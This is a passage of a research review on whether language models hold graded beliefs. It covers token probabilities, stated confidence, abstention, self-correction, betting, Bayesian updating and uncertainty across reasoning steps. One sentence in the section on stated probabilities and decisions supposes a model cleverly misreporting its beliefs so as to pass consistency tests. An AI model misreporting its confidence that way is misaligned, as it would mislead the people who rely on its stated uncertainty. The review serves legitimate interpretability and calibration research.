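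All eight models abstained more often when their answer was wrong. In the four models that did not reason first, the rescaled token probability predicted abstention about as well as it predicted whether the answer was right. The token probability still helped to predict abstention after Kumaran removed what it shared with verbal confidence.

So the information behind the token probability is related to a decision the model makes later, from a different set of options. But this is only a correlation. The later prompt included the answer but not its probability, and a question that makes the probability low could separately make the model reluctant to commit to the answer.

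Verbal confidence, by contrast, predicted the decision to answer or abstain better than it predicted correctness in almost every case. The part that token probabilities could not account for still predicted abstention, but was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit to the answer, rather than an estimate of whether the answer is correct.

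These two descriptions are compatible. Someone with poor judgment may be most willing to act on the claims they feel surest of, even if those claims are no more likely to be true than others, and we would still say they have degrees of belief. But readiness to commit could also vary for reasons unrelated to belief, such as general caution about medical questions. To tell whether belief explains the variation, researchers would need to know what else the state affects.

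There is some evidence that a model's verbal confidence and its decision to answer or abstain depend partly on the same internal state. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before the prompt had mentioned abstaining, predicted whether the model would later commit to that answer. Given one answer the model would commit to and one it would not, the probe ranked them correctly 94 percent of the time. A similar probe for correctness reached only 66 percent. Steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence also changed how often the model abstained. This is more convincing than the steering in the four-phase study because the direction came from activations recorded before the prompt mentioned abstaining.

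### Catching and correcting errors

Confidence could also help a model notice its mistakes. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* reports that Gemma 3 27B evaluates its answer at the newline that follows it. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this evaluation does anything besides produce a confidence rating.

Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions and rated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct, yes or no. Finally, they asked what it believed the correct answer was. Gemma accepted 98 percent of its right answers, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5 percent for its first answers to 79.2 percent for its final ones.

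Among Gemma's wrong answers, the average log probability of the tokens predicted about as well as chance whether the model would accept or reject the answer. Verbal confidence ranked an accepted error above a rejected one a little over 70 percent of the time, and a probe at the newline did so 96 percent of the time.

A system whose confidence came only from token probabilities could still conclude that its answer was probably wrong, for example if its most probable answer had a probability of only 0.3. This undermines Kumaran and colleagues' argument that such a system could not detect its own errors because it chose the answer it found most probable. A better argument that Gemma's confidence does not come only from token probabilities is that its verdicts on its errors did not follow those probabilities.

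To test whether the newline influences the verdict, the researchers used patching again. Without information about the answer, Gemma could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, but restoring the newline in one layer brought back about 74 percent of this ability. Removing the information at the newline alone made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carried it too. Disrupting both positions made Gemma do worse than disrupting only the last token. The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results.

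A yes-or-no verdict is close to a confidence report, so it adds little to the range of uses, but changing an answer is a more distinct use. Gemma changed 97 percent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 percent of those it had accepted. But the final prompt included its verdict, so it could have changed an answer just because it read that it had rejected it. The wrong answers it accepted are more informative, because the written verdict was "yes" for all of them. A probe at the newline still predicted fairly well which of these Gemma would change, while verbal confidence and the other behavioural measures hardly did. The strength of the evaluation therefore seems to matter beyond the written verdict, although the researchers did not alter that strength directly to see whether the revisions changed.

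When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about a third of the time. Its verbal confidence did not predict which changes would succeed. The probe did slightly better, ranking a successful change above an unsuccessful one 61 percent of the time. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was 86 percent, but a probe trained on either task was close to useless on the other. The probes therefore do not seem to read a single measure of the chance of a successful correction that the model uses across subjects.

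## Whether one degree of belief serves many decisions and takes in new evidence

A more demanding test than abstention is whether a single number can account for a model's answers to many questions about the same uncertain fact. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran this test on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

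The cases came from three domains. In the first, the models read a short profile of a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, and the researchers wrote 16 prompts for each case.

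Three prompts asked how likely something was, for example that the patient had kidney disease. The model had to give a number, choose a range of probabilities, or choose a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 prompts asked for a decision. One simply asked whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 also told the model how to weigh the risks, using three framings:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3 percent.
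- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise.

These framings pose the same problem for anyone who wants the best result on average. If the probability of disease is $p$, the expected gain from the bet is $2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$, which is positive when $p$ is above one third. Replacing the 2 with 4, 9 or 19 lowers the threshold to 20, 10 or 5 percent. The researchers used all four values in each framing.

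They then supposed that the model has a degree of belief $z$ about each case, which nobody observes directly. The probability that the model says yes to decision $j$ depends on $z$ as follows:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \text{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The slope $\beta_j$ is positive, so a higher $z$ always makes a yes more likely. A larger slope makes the model switch more sharply from no to yes. Both answers are equally likely at $\text{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$. For the two-point bet, $\beta_j = 3$ and $\alpha_j = 2.08$ would put this point at $z = 1/3$, where it should be. The model would then accept the bet 89 percent of the time at $z = 0.5$ and 11 percent at $z = 0.2$.

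The formula's simplicity matters because flexible enough formulas could encode any set of 16 answers in a single number. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated $z$ from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

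### What one number predicted

Predictions for the most capable models had a concordance between about 0.8 and 0.95. Concordance is the chance that the prediction correctly ranks two cases the model answered differently, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for less capable models scored much lower. Giving each case a second hidden number made almost no difference, so a single number seems to capture most of what the 16 answers have in common.

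For the best models, the predictions remained accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to two framings and two domains and tested it on the third framing in the third domain. This is more impressive than predicting familiar kinds of decision, because it means the number had much the same relation to a bet about a werewolf as to the screening of a patient.

A single stated probability was also nearly as informative as all the other answers combined, giving over 90 percent of the predictive performance for the best models. This fits Kumaran's finding that a model's stated confidence predicts what it will do well, even where it doesn't reliably predict whether the model is right.

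The strongest model also followed the instructed thresholds most closely. Weaker models, like people who dislike risk, often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have degrees of belief, since its answers in every framing rise and fall together, but that it doesn't hold them as probabilities. It might give a probability of 60 percent and still refuse a bet that is worth taking at any probability above 33 percent.

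Together, these tasks cover a much wider range of uses than abstention does. The payoffs in a bet are arbitrary, and a model has to combine them with its view of the patient to decide well. However, Smolin and Wilder measured the models' written answers, not token probabilities, and each prompt asked for reasoning before the answer. A model could write that the risk was about 25 percent, compare that figure with 33.3 percent and decline the bet. The written figure would then connect the belief with the decision, so the model would not need an internal state that could do so by itself.

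### Whether the number is a state of the model

The main objection to treating $z$ as a degree of belief is that all 16 prompts contained the same patient profile, so the model could have computed each answer separately and still produced answers that a single number predicts well. Two competent doctors in different hospitals could show the same pattern if one estimated the probability of disease for 500 patients and the other decided which bets to accept about them. A single number for each patient would predict both doctors' answers well, even though no state in either doctor produced both sets of answers.

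One could check for this by predicting one model's decisions from another model's stated probabilities. If these predictions were as good as those from the model's own probabilities, $z$ would mostly describe the patient. Song and colleagues used the same reasoning when they tested whether models' judgments about grammar drew on their own probabilities. But a model's own probabilities could predict its decisions better just because it makes the same mistakes each time it reads a profile, so better predictions would not settle the question.

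An intervention would be more decisive. The prompt should give the profile before the question, so that the activations at the profile are the same whichever question follows. (In the kidney disease prompts the question came first, so a model could have processed the profile differently for each question.) Researchers would then look for a direction in those activations that changes the stated probability, and steer along it until that probability rises from 25 to 40 percent. Without changing the profile's text, they would ask for the other decisions and have the model answer with no written reasoning.

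If one state serves all these purposes, the model should now accept the two-point bet and screen the patient under the 33.3 percent rule. Its decisions at the lower thresholds should stay the same, since 25 percent was already high enough. It should also become less willing to bet that the patient is healthy, which would rule out the possibility that steering just makes it say yes more often. If the model instead calculates each answer separately, steering might change the stated probability but not the bets. Anthropic's experiment with the Spanish passage made the same kind of comparison, and found that the model's answers about the language no longer matched the language it wrote in.

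The test for belief is whether the state that forms on one reading could have been used to answer any of the questions. Recalculation would not by itself count against belief, just as it doesn't when a model rereads a conversation and computes the same activations again. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a similar problem with a game of twenty questions, in which the model has to choose a secret target, keep to it and answer yes or no. Its answers could all fit some target even if it had not chosen one beforehand.

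### Information that the stated probability leaves out

A stated probability could predict a model's decisions well and still omit some of what the model uses to make them. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in four medical tasks. They asked models for the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

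Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30 percent chance of heart disease, and 40 percent of those it diagnoses with the disease have it, compared with 20 percent of those it declares healthy. The model's decisions then contain information about the patients that the stated probability does not. If the stated probability contained everything the model used, also knowing its decision would not help us predict who is ill. Yamin and colleagues test for this condition, which they call sufficiency, and show that it follows from a very broad model of rational choice, whatever the decision-maker's goals.

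All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, though the failures were usually small for the stronger models. Using the model's decision along with its stated probability to predict the patient's condition reduced the error by an average of 5 percent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. The failures were larger on the heart disease task, where the reduction averaged 16 percent across the models.

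These failures don't show that the decisions come from a different state, because a stated probability and a decision could both be noisy expressions of one degree of belief. A thermometer reading and a nurse's hand on the forehead both respond to a patient's temperature, but the nurse's judgment can still add information to an imprecise reading. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for this noise by estimating $z$ from many answers. For capable models, they found that the decisions added little information about the true outcome beyond that estimate. Their version of the test is easier to pass, though, because the estimate also used the decisions.

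Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task. The other six results fit a consistent direction but were too weak to establish it. Passing both tests would show only that a rational agent with those beliefs could have behaved as the model did. A model that misreported its beliefs cleverly enough could also pass.

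### Bets against a model's own confidence

The evidence so far concerns stated probabilities. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) also compared models' actions with their token probabilities. It used seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether any of three AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027.

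They measured confidence by asking the model for a probability, or by having it reply with "T" or "F" and comparing the probabilities of those two tokens. They then showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event 60 percent when the market gives it 50 percent should bet on the event. On both measures, every model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79 percent of the time. In many cases, the GPT models bet on the opposite side more than half the time.

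A sensible bettor might move their estimate towards the market price, because the price is itself evidence and the prompt described the market as fair. That could explain the models' small bets but not their bets on the wrong side. Someone who moves part of the way from 60 percent towards 50 still thinks the event is more likely than the market price implies.

The other excuse is better, but it applies mainly to the token probabilities. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found in their work on abstention that these are often too extreme. If the token probability is 0.99, the market price is 0.90, and a rescaled probability would be 0.80, then betting on the event makes sense under the raw figure, but betting against it makes sense under the rescaled one. A model could therefore use the information behind its token probability and still bet against the event. This does not explain why models also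 bet against the probabilities they stated.

When Pal and colleagues changed the model's goal from maximising its expected winnings to maximising the expected logarithm of its wealth, the directions of its bets stayed much the same, with a correlation of around 85 to 90 percent. Something fairly stable seems to guide the bets, though neither measure of confidence captures it well. Pal and colleagues find it convincing that a model may act on a belief that none of their measures captures, but they also think it plausible that a model has no fixed confidence at all. If the first explanation is right, the result is evidence against treating the token probability as a credence, but not evidence that the model lacks credences.

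A more favourable result comes from *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study in which models bet fictional coins on their answers. Answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were correct about 99 percent of the time, while those backed by very small bets were much less reliable. Bet size can therefore be a good indicator of accuracy. This is compatible with Pal and colleagues' findings, because they compared bets with separately measured confidence, whereas the pilot compared bets with whether the answers were correct. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that a model can act consistently with its confidence without being well calibrated, and vice versa.

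### Standing by an answer

Pal and colleagues' other experiment on action tested how models respond when a user says their answer is wrong. A model that uses its confidence should defend its surest answers most often. The researchers scored this from −1, where the model always gives way more readily on surer answers, to +1, where it always gives way more readily on less sure ones. The token probability here was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct, not the probability of the answer's own words.

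On this measure, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 across four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.04, so it showed almost no such pattern overall, but it scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, where it gave up its surest answers most readily. A model's score on one subject was a poor predictor of its score on another.

Better calibration did not mean more consistent behaviour either. The table gives averages for each way of measuring confidence.

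| Measure of confidence | Calibration error | Consistency with actions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Stated confidence | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Agreement among repeated samples | 0.12 | 0.61 |

Stated confidence was far better calibrated than the token probabilities but matched the models' actions less closely. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which stated confidence stays informative as the penalty for mistakes rises but models still fail to abstain when they should.

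Pal and colleagues also tried reminders on the three open models. Telling a model to stick to beliefs it was confident in and be flexible about the others raised its consistency with sampled confidence by 0.12, and with token probability by 0.06. When they instead asked it to write down its confidence after its answer, the increases were 0.19 and 0.01.

If we use reminders to test whether information is neglected or isolated, the information behind repeated samples seems more available than the token probability. But the evidence is weak because the models were small and their token probabilities were already noisy measures. In the second case, the model could also read its written confidence when the user challenged the answer, so it could have relied on that text.

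### Wrong beliefs and wrong decisions

When a model makes a bad decision, its probability estimate may be wrong, or it may have used a good estimate badly. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors by giving models problems with known answers. Each prompt contained a table of past cases, from which a reader could calculate the probability of a positive outcome in a new case. The researchers asked the models for this probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision with stated costs.

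Suppose the true probability is 0.4, a false positive carries a loss of 3 and a missed positive carries a loss of 7. Answering yes has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and answering no has one of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, so yes is better. A model that reports a probability of 0.2 should answer no, because at that probability the expected loss is 2.4 for yes and only 1.4 for no. Its mistaken estimate would then raise its true expected loss by 2.8 − 1.8 = 1. Sun and colleagues call this increase the belief loss. The optimisation residual is any remaining difference between the model's actual decision and the one its reported probability implies.

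If this model answers yes anyway, its residual is −1, which cancels the belief loss. A negative residual suggests that the model based its decision on something better than the probability it reported.

With the simplest tables, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort made no costly errors at any of the nine thresholds. When the tables had more columns, models that had handled the simple ones well erred mainly because their estimates were wrong. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 had large residuals even on the simplest tables. Some of these came from trouble with the costs, since it chose the right action only 87 to 90 percent of the time even when the prompt gave it the probability. At medium effort, it chose reliably once it had the probability. Sun and colleagues infer that its remaining residuals came mostly from a mismatch between the probability it reported and the one it acted on.

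They then trained the open model Qwen3-8B in different ways. If reports and decisions draw on the same state, training that improves the reports by improving that state should also improve the decisions. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the reports, but it improved decisions much less when the model made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but improved the reported probabilities only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B showed broadly the same pattern.

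Sun and colleagues suggest that training on decisions may teach a shortcut that bypasses the estimate. This is some of the best evidence that estimating and deciding can be separate abilities, though it comes from small models. It doesn't show that they were separate before training, which could have created the shortcut. The untrained model made better decisions when the probability it had just reported was in its context, even though its estimates were no better. The written probability therefore linked the estimate to the decision, which the network had not done reliably without it.

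### Reasons that a model gives for its choices

A model's choices can follow a consistent pattern that the model doesn't reliably report. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs that differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the attribute that had mattered most. A simple formula with a weight for each attribute predicted 80 percent of new choices, but the attribute the models named had the most influence in the formula only 61 percent of the time.

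Some of these mismatches were close calls between two attributes. But in 314 cases where the formula and the model identified different attributes, removing the formula's attribute changed the model's choice 59 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the one the model had named, so the formula was often the better guide to what drove the choice. These weights are closer to preferences than to credences, but they too are graded and affect decisions even though the model can't fully report them.

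### One update, step by step

Degrees of belief should also respond to evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a patient has an infection. A test comes back positive, and positive results are four times as common among infected patients as among others. This factor of four is the likelihood ratio. The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

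$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 4 \approx 1.71, \qquad \frac{1.71}{1 + 1.71} \approx 0.63$$

The doctor should now be about 63 percent sure, and this updated probability is called the posterior. Under Bayes' theorem, the prior (here 0.3) and the likelihood ratio determine the posterior, so researchers can test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other even when they don't know the right answer.

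### Updating in token probabilities

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on the token probabilities of base models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one example, the text names either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare as someone's favourite author, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers."

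The researchers measured how probable this sentence was after each author's name, and how much it changed the probability of each name when it came first. For two options $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' theorem requires that

$$\ln\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \ln\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

The left side is the update the model makes, and the right side is the update it should make according to its own probabilities. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two across 6,460 comparisons. It ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model and rose strongly with model size.

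The updates were too small, however. The larger models' probabilities shifted by only about 0.33 to 0.48 for each unit of change that the theorem required. At a slope of 0.48, the doctor's likelihood ratio of 4 would have the effect of a ratio of about 1.95, and the probability of infection would rise from 0.30 to 0.46 instead of 0.63. The true shortfall may be smaller, because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, and this noise in the required updates would lower the measured slope. Imran and colleagues link the shortfall to how improbable the evidence sentences were.

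We would expect a positive correlation from a good text predictor, whether or not it has beliefs. People tend to mention Austen and social observation together, in either order. A model that has learned both patterns will roughly obey Bayes' theorem just by predicting text well. All the probabilities in this experiment also serve the same purpose, predicting what comes next. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not be a good stand-in for the beliefs that matter to action.

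Pal and colleagues found larger errors in models trained as assistants, again using token probabilities. They gave a model some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient was diabetic, and then revealed the rest. The model's new probability typically differed from the one Bayes' theorem required by about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every model except GPT-4o, the probability after seeing all the measurements predicted the diagnosis less well than the one before. Extreme token probabilities could account for part of this too, since a model that jumps from 0.02 to 0.98 will look very inconsistent even if it has only moved from doubtful to fairly confident.

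*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) also used token probabilities, but tested a case with no new evidence. A model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Because those answers were sampled from the model's own probabilities, they added no evidence about the question, so the probability of each option should have stayed the same on average. For example, if the model gives option A a probability of 0.7, and reading its own answer "A" raises this to 0.8, then reading any other answer should lower it to about 0.47, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.47 ≈ 0.7. In the experiment, the average drifted during the early answers, so the models seem to have treated their own guesses as evidence.

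### Coherence in stated probabilities

Early research on stated probabilities found similar problems. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tested whether models' judgments obeyed simple identities. For example, the probability of rain plus the probability of wind must equal the probability of both plus the probability of at least one. The models often broke these rules in systematic ways that resemble human errors. Their answers to a repeated question also varied as people's do, most of all for events of middling probability.

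Smolin and Wilder cite *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026), along with Zhu and Griffiths, as evidence that the beliefs models express as probabilities do not obey the axioms of probability. To study how models defer to users, *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's stated posterior with the posterior implied by its stated prior. It does not assume that either number reflects an internal state. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to conversations in which evidence arrives over many turns, because most tests score only the final answer.

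How a researcher collects the probabilities makes a large difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that beliefs elicited in different conversations often broke basic rules, including the rule that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. In a single conversation, stronger models were mostly coherent. But a model that has written 60 percent for one of two possibilities has that figure in its context and can get the other by subtraction. As with Sun and colleagues' decisions, the consistency may come from the text. Without reasoning, none of the model families updated accurately, even in a simple problem where a short formula gives the posterior.

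Incoherence alone does not rule out degrees of belief, since people are incoherent too and often keep beliefs in separate fragments. Yamin and colleagues' results also suggest that incoherence is a different fault from acting against one's stated beliefs. They asked models for the risk of a condition with and without a further fact about the patient. If half of such patients exercise, and the risk is 10 percent for those who do and 30 percent for those who don't, the risk for a patient whose exercise habits are unknown should be 20 percent. The models' estimates usually failed to add up in this way, and by much more than those of a simple statistical program trained on the same data. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities well did not necessarily do better on this test. A model's stated probability can therefore predict its decision about one patient well and still fit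 poorly with its answers to closely related questions.

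## Whether uncertainty carries through a chain of reasoning

Suppose a model has to work out whether Anna will come to a meeting. It is 70 percent sure that the meeting is on Tuesday and thinks it is otherwise on Wednesday. If the meeting is on Tuesday, there is a 0.8 chance that she will come, and if it is on Wednesday, the chance is 0.1. The probability that she will come is therefore

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$$

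Now suppose the model reasons in writing and begins with "The meeting is on Tuesday." It would then give Anna a probability of 0.8 if it treated that statement as certain, but 0.59 if it still accounted for its uncertainty.

Averaging over many runs would hide this difference. If 70 runs out of 100 begin with Tuesday and end at 0.8, and the other 30 begin with Wednesday and end at 0.1, the average is 0.59, though no run gives that figure. An observer could get the right probability by averaging the runs of a model that never carries uncertainty from one step to the next.

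A direct test would leave the sentence about Tuesday unchanged but alter the activations behind it so that the probability of "Tuesday" fell from 0.7 to 0.5. If later steps used that probability, the figure for Anna would fall from 0.59 to 0.45. Most of the relevant experiments are less direct.

### Branching from the same reasoning

Smolin and Wilder tested how a model's probability estimates depend on what it has already written. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases from each of three domains. In one domain, the question was whether a certain player was a werewolf. For each case, the researchers sampled five passages of reasoning without asking for a number, then sampled five separate probability estimates after each passage. This produced 750 estimates per model and domain.

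A model's estimates for the same case were more alike when they followed the same passage, and the choice of passage typically explained about half of their variance. In a second experiment, the researchers asked all 16 questions after each of 20 passages. They could generally predict the decisions better from probabilities stated after the same passage than from those stated after a different one, and could likewise predict the probabilities better from decisions made after the same passage.

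Written reasoning therefore changes a model's estimates and its decisions together, as we would expect if it changes the model's degree of belief. But the experiment does not show that the model uses the token probabilities from its earlier reasoning. If only one of two passages includes the player's suspicious vote, the difference in wording is enough to explain why the estimates differ. The token probabilities in a passage are also the same for every estimate that follows it, because they depend only on the text and the network's weights, so the design can't separate their effect from the effect of the words.

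### Doubts that should add up

A model could carry uncertainty from one step to the next by writing it down. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems and, after each step, wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was right. If the step confidence is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the overall confidence should be the product of the step confidences so far. For example, after five steps at 95 percent each, the overall confidence should be about 77 percent.

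Instead, the second figure was mostly the same as the first. At the step where a solution first went wrong, the two figures differed by less than half a percentage point on average. In Qwen2.5-7B, the second figure was about 9 points higher than the product. In the other three models it was less than 2 points higher, but those models were so confident in every step that the product was also close to 100 percent, which left little room for the failure to show.

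The models' confidence also predicted their mistakes poorly. At the first error, their average confidence that the solution was still on track was 95 to 99.9 percent. When Theron compared steps at the same position in different solutions, confidence was higher for a sound step than for a faulty one only 50 to 56 percent of the time.

Theron then cut solutions off after the first mistake, replaced both percentages with either 95 or 10, and let the model continue. All four models reached the right answer more often with 10 percent than with 95. The share of right answers rose from 2.0 to 24.5 percent in Phi-4, the largest of the models, but only from 4.7 to 8.4 percent in Mistral. In Llama, a figure of 50 percent had an intermediate effect, so its response depended on how much doubt the text expressed. Inserting 10 percent after a correct step lowered the share of right answers, by as much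 as 22.8 percentage points when the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine the work if confidence fell below 50 percent.

These models can use a doubt stated in the text, but they rarely state one themselves where it would help. The inserted figure supplied the missing information, so the result isn't clear evidence that they were neglecting a doubt they already had. Theron did not measure token probabilities, and newer models trained to reason at length may do better.

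### Alternatives in the hidden states

A model's activations might record alternatives that its text does not mention. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) looked for these alternatives in the small model Llama 3.2 3B. At each word of a written solution, they swapped in other likely words and sampled many continuations to estimate how often each final answer followed. They then trained probes to predict this distribution of answers from the activations at that word.

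The probes on Llama had a prediction error of 0.11, where 0 is perfect and always predicting equal chances scores 1.53. Probes on Gemma 2 2B, which read the same text, had an error of 0.19. Most of the information the probes needed was therefore available to any capable reader of the solution. Llama's activations seem to have contained some additional information, although Gemma was also smaller and may simply have processed the text less well. The experiment covered only ten questions.

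These probes predicted how the reasoning might continue, but uncertainty carries forward only if the activations after "Tuesday" still reflect how likely "Wednesday" was. An example from Zur and colleagues suggests that an alternative can disappear quickly. A shop sells a book for 27.50 at a 10 percent profit, and the question is what profit or loss it would make at 25.75. The model correctly calculated that the book had cost 25.00, so the answer is a 3 percent profit. But it then wrote "loss", and after that it nearly always ended with a 3 percent loss. Steering the model towards the right answer often worked before this word but almost never afterwards.

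Across this solution, steering towards the right answer worked better at points where the model was more likely to reach that answer anyway, with a correlation of 0.57. This fits the idea that a model can still take alternative paths until it commits to one in writing. It doesn't show that any uncertainty remains afterwards, and in this case little seems to have remained.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also finds that models plan only a short way ahead as they reason. Signals from a few positions were enough to characterise the uncertainty of a whole chain, so much of that uncertainty may arise at a few crucial steps, where failing to carry it forward would matter most.

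### Longer answers, hedges and second thoughts

Earlier uncertainty might also show in the length of a model's reasoning, because the model could respond to it by checking its work, hedging or going back to a rejected option. *U-Space* (2026) reports that, on four sets of questions, the median length of reasoning was 1.33 to 4.79 times as great for wrong answers as for right ones, though the lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

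Length can be a surprisingly good signal of whether an answer is right. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), it ranked right answers above wrong ones 84 to 93 percent of the time on a set of mathematics problems, in all eight models tested. The signal was as strong in models without special training for reasoning as in models with it, which counts against an earlier claim that such training creates the signal. But it weakened in every model when the researchers fitted it to one set of questions and applied it to another.

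The simplest explanation is that hard problems need more steps and also lead to more mistakes. A student's longest exam answer may well be the worst one, even if the student felt sure of it. An observer can therefore use length to help predict accuracy, but length does not show that the model retained an earlier doubt.

How a model's uncertainty changes over a whole solution also helps predict whether the solution is correct. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) summarises these changes with features such as how steeply the uncertainty falls. These features ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones up to 81 percent of the time. But here too, an observer who can see the uncertainty at every step does the calculation, and the model need not use the result.

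Hedging would be more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong answers on two tasks, controlling for length. Hedging words such as "maybe" were more frequent in the reasoning behind wrong answers on one task, but there was no clear difference on the other. How often the models corrected themselves did not clearly differ on either task.

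Something inside the network must still lead a model to write "Wait" and reconsider, as Kumaran and colleagues point out in their work on verbal confidence. One candidate is the evaluation they found just after an answer. If the same kind of evaluation follows each step of reasoning, it could prompt the model to go back without using the token probability.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025. The models often stated more than 85 percent confidence in wrong answers, and they became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. We would expect this if some uncertainty were lost at each step, but it could also happen because a model assigns more confidence to an answer when a longer argument supports it.

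Mei and colleagues also asked models to look for flaws in the finished reasoning and rate their confidence in the answer again. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Where it helped, the models could have found reasons for doubt by rereading the text, without having kept a record of their original uncertainty.

### Feeding the whole distribution back

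*Soft Thinking* (2025) describes a method that passes the whole distribution back to the model instead of a single drawn token. It averages the tokens' starting vectors, weighted by probability. After the first step about the meeting, the next input would be 0.7 times the vector for "Tuesday" plus 0.3 times the vector for "Wednesday". The paper reports that this improved accuracy and says it lets a model explore several lines of reasoning in parallel.

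Token probabilities could feed directly into later reasoning if a model's input at each step were a mix of possible tokens, weighted by probability, instead of a single token. But models seem to make little use of the extra information in the mix. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested this method in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025), using three models with 32 billion parameters and eight sets of mathematics, science and programming questions. Average accuracy was 2 to 6 percentage points lower than with ordinary sampling. Over nearly a million steps, the model's prediction after a mixed input was almost always close to its prediction after the most probable token alone.

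They also tested fairly even mixtures, choosing steps where the two leading tokens would lead to different continuations and giving them weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Words that would follow from each token appeared in the first two or three layers, but then those for the second token faded and those for the first took over. Adding randomness to the weights improved accuracy, apparently because it stopped the model from always following the top-ranked token.

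Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found much the same in QwQ-32B, one of the models Wu and colleagues used. Replacing a mixed input with its leading token hardly changed the activations. This result is weaker than it looks, because one token dominated most of the mixtures. On average, they were about as uncertain as a 95–5 split between two tokens. When the model was more uncertain, it was often choosing between prepositions or punctuation marks, and in those cases there was no factual doubt for later steps to use.

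Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing the mixtures. One was half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky". A model that preserved the weights would give "red" a probability of 50 percent when asked what colour this was. In tests with six such mixtures and ten wordings of the question, the models gave the colour of the most heavily weighted word an average probability of 99.5 percent.

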